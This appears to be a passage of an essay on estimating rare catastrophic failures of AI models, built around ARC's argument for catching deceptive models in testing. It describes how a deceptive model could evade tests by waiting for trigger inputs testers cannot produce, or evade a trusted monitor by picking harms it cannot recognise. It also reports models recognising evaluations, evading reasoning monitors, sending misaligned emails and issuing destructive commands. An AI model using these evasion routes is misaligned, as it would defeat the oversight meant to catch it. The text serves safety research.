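ARC argues that a deceptive model could be distinguished from an honest one in testing, because it will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, while an honest model is very unlikely to take a catastrophic action by accident. Suppose the action needs 50 steps, and an honest model would take each one by mistake one time in 100, independently. It would then complete the action with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A deceptive model that mistakes one test in a trillion for a real opportunity would complete it 10⁸⁸ times as often, so the two could be distinguished even if the estimate were wrong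 by many orders of magnitude.

How often the model makes such mistakes depends on how cautious it is. Suppose it acts only when it is at least 99.9999% sure that a situation is real, its confidence is well founded, and it meets tests and real situations equally often. Every input on which it acts is then at least about a million times more likely in real use than in testing, so K is at least about a million for every failing input. If the model fails once in a million real uses, its probability of failing in testing is at most about 10⁻¹². The argument still works, but the more cautious the model is, the smaller the probability the estimator has to detect.

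Standard tests are easy for a model to recognise, so it could behave well in them and badly in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for their simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, so it would be much harder for a model to behave badly only in real use. The problem with standard tests seems to be growing. The newsletter Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor's did, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research considered its own tests of limited use as a result.

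ARC gives a counterexample to its own argument. A deceptive model might know that it will eventually meet a particular input that offers a good opportunity, while the testers either don't know about that input or can't produce it. The input could be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, as in the example described earlier, or a future event that the model has predicted from its knowledge of society. Such a model could wait for the input without judging whether each situation is real, so the risk measured in testing could be practically zero.

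The argument therefore holds only if the test distribution includes inputs that the model would misclassify as a real opportunity to cause harm. ARC hopes to fill this gap by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate accounts for any dangerous inputs the model predicts. This would require extracting a model's predictions about the future even when it has a reason to hide them, which is itself a hard research problem.

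### What the detector misses

A deceptive model can also escape notice by choosing harms the catastrophe detector doesn't recognise. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted model examine each action the stronger model proposes. The weaker model would get more time to think, and could question the stronger model about each part of the action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand.

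As with training against a flawed detector, the dangerous case is a catastrophe that the detector cannot recognise. A deceptive model that knew how to cause such a catastrophe could take only that action, and the probability that the detector flags a failure would be exactly zero. ARC hopes to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from those the model chose in order to look harmless.

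Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a similar weakness. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra models could evade them, though mostly in tests that instructed the models to do so.

Detectors also fail for ordinary reasons. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, which by the rule of three would put the defect rate below about 3%. People who read the same conversations found 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the software did not count these notes as failures. It recorded a failure only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule.

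### When false alarms outnumber failures

Suppose a detector catches a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs. If the true failure rate is θ, the share of outputs it flags is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ), which gives θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It doesn't work for the food-ordering check, which flagged nothing, so r and f are both zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

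False alarms matter most when failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, so about half of all flagged items are false alarms. The judge in an earlier example wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, while the true failure rate was one in a million. To correct for these false alarms and get the true rate to within about 10%, a tester would have to know the judge's false-alarm rate, f, to within 10⁻⁷, which would take about two billion answers already known to be harmless.

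Checking the flagged answers by hand takes much less work. But activation extrapolation and mechanistic estimates produce a probability without flagging any answers to check.

The argument about deceptive models assumes that an honest model almost never triggers the detector, so false alarms weaken this argument too. ARC notes that some harmless actions might fool the weaker model, much as small changes to an image can fool a classifier. If an honest model triggers the detector once in 50,000 actions, a deceptive model that adds one real attempt in a trillion will look the same.

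### Why not check every output in use?

A commenter on ARC's post objected that if the detector is a weak model that needs only one quick pass over each output, developers could run it during deployment and block whatever it flags. The commenter thought this would solve most of the problems the estimate is meant to solve.

One of the post's authors replied that monitoring doesn't produce a model that is unlikely to attempt a catastrophe, and that there may be no safe action to take instead of the blocked one. For example, if an agent is controlling a chemical plant in an emergency, blocking its command could cause an explosion. The ARC post also assumes that checking every output would cost too much, which is plausible for a detector that runs experiments.

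The commenter accepted the point about safe alternatives, but noted that training against the estimate would also need a robust detector. The author agreed, but thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. A detector that weak would be useless as a filter, but an estimate that is a million times too low can still distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one if the estimator can detect probabilities that small.

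The objection is still strong for most current uses, because there is usually a safe alternative. A chatbot can refuse, and a coding agent can wait for a person. Estimation has the clearest advantage when the detector is too slow or expensive to run on every output, but such a detector is also harder to analyse. If it reasons for thousands of tokens, the estimator has to predict the result of that reasoning. The commenter doubted that methods designed for a single pass through a network would extend to such long reasoning. The author expected a smaller gap between the two cases, because handling even a single pass probably requires solving most of the hard problems.

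### When the model's actions change its inputs

An agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, so its actions partly determine its later inputs. Suppose one web page in a million contains hidden instructions that make an agent delete a database. An agent that opens five pages per task will fail on about five tasks in a million. A new version that opens 50 pages will fail on about 50, even if it is no easier to fool. A test that shows both versions the same pages would miss the difference.

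A deceptive agent could also investigate before acting. It might check whether a website is live or whether a payment has reached a bank account, and so make fewer of the mistakes that ARC's argument relies on.

The probability of a whole run is a product of the model's choices and the world's responses:

P(run) = P(first prompt) × Π P(action | history) × Π P(response | history).

Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to conversations by having a simulated user write the user's responses. The simulated user behaves the same way with the original model and the proposal, so its probabilities cancel and the weight depends only on the model's tokens. But the estimate applies to conversations with the simulated user. If real responses can be up to 10% more likely than simulated ones at each step, the guaranteed K again reaches a million after 145 steps.

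Williams and colleagues observe that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Rebuilding every outside system exactly as it was is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. They therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 runs by coding agents at OpenAI. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

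To test how realistic the simulator was, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it had all of it. This is a good result for measuring common misbehaviour, but it is little evidence about rare cases. If a response mattered in only one run in 100,000 and the simulator always got it wrong, the score would hardly change. Even with a perfect simulator, 120,000 runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate is probably below one in 40,000.

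Developers don't always report such limits. Reichherzer and colleagues object that "zero is not a rate", citing OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% and states that the model made no attempt to get around an automatic reviewer.

The failure rate per action also doesn't determine the rate per run. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language models ran competing businesses and emailed one another. An AI judge classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned. The 79 runs by individual agents averaged 33 emails each. If misaligned emails had occurred independently, about 99% of runs of that length would have included at least one. The actual figure was 74.7%, so some agents misbehaved repeatedly while others never did. All three AI judges in the study found less misalignment than people did.

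People can also lower the failure rate by stepping in before a mistake does damage. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and finds that most cases of misalignment did no damage to the system, partly because developers caught problems as they arose. It warns that this protection is unlikely to scale as agents work for longer and in the background. If developers catch 99% of an agent's destructive commands before they run, the same agent doing the same tasks with nobody watching would destroy data 100 times as often.
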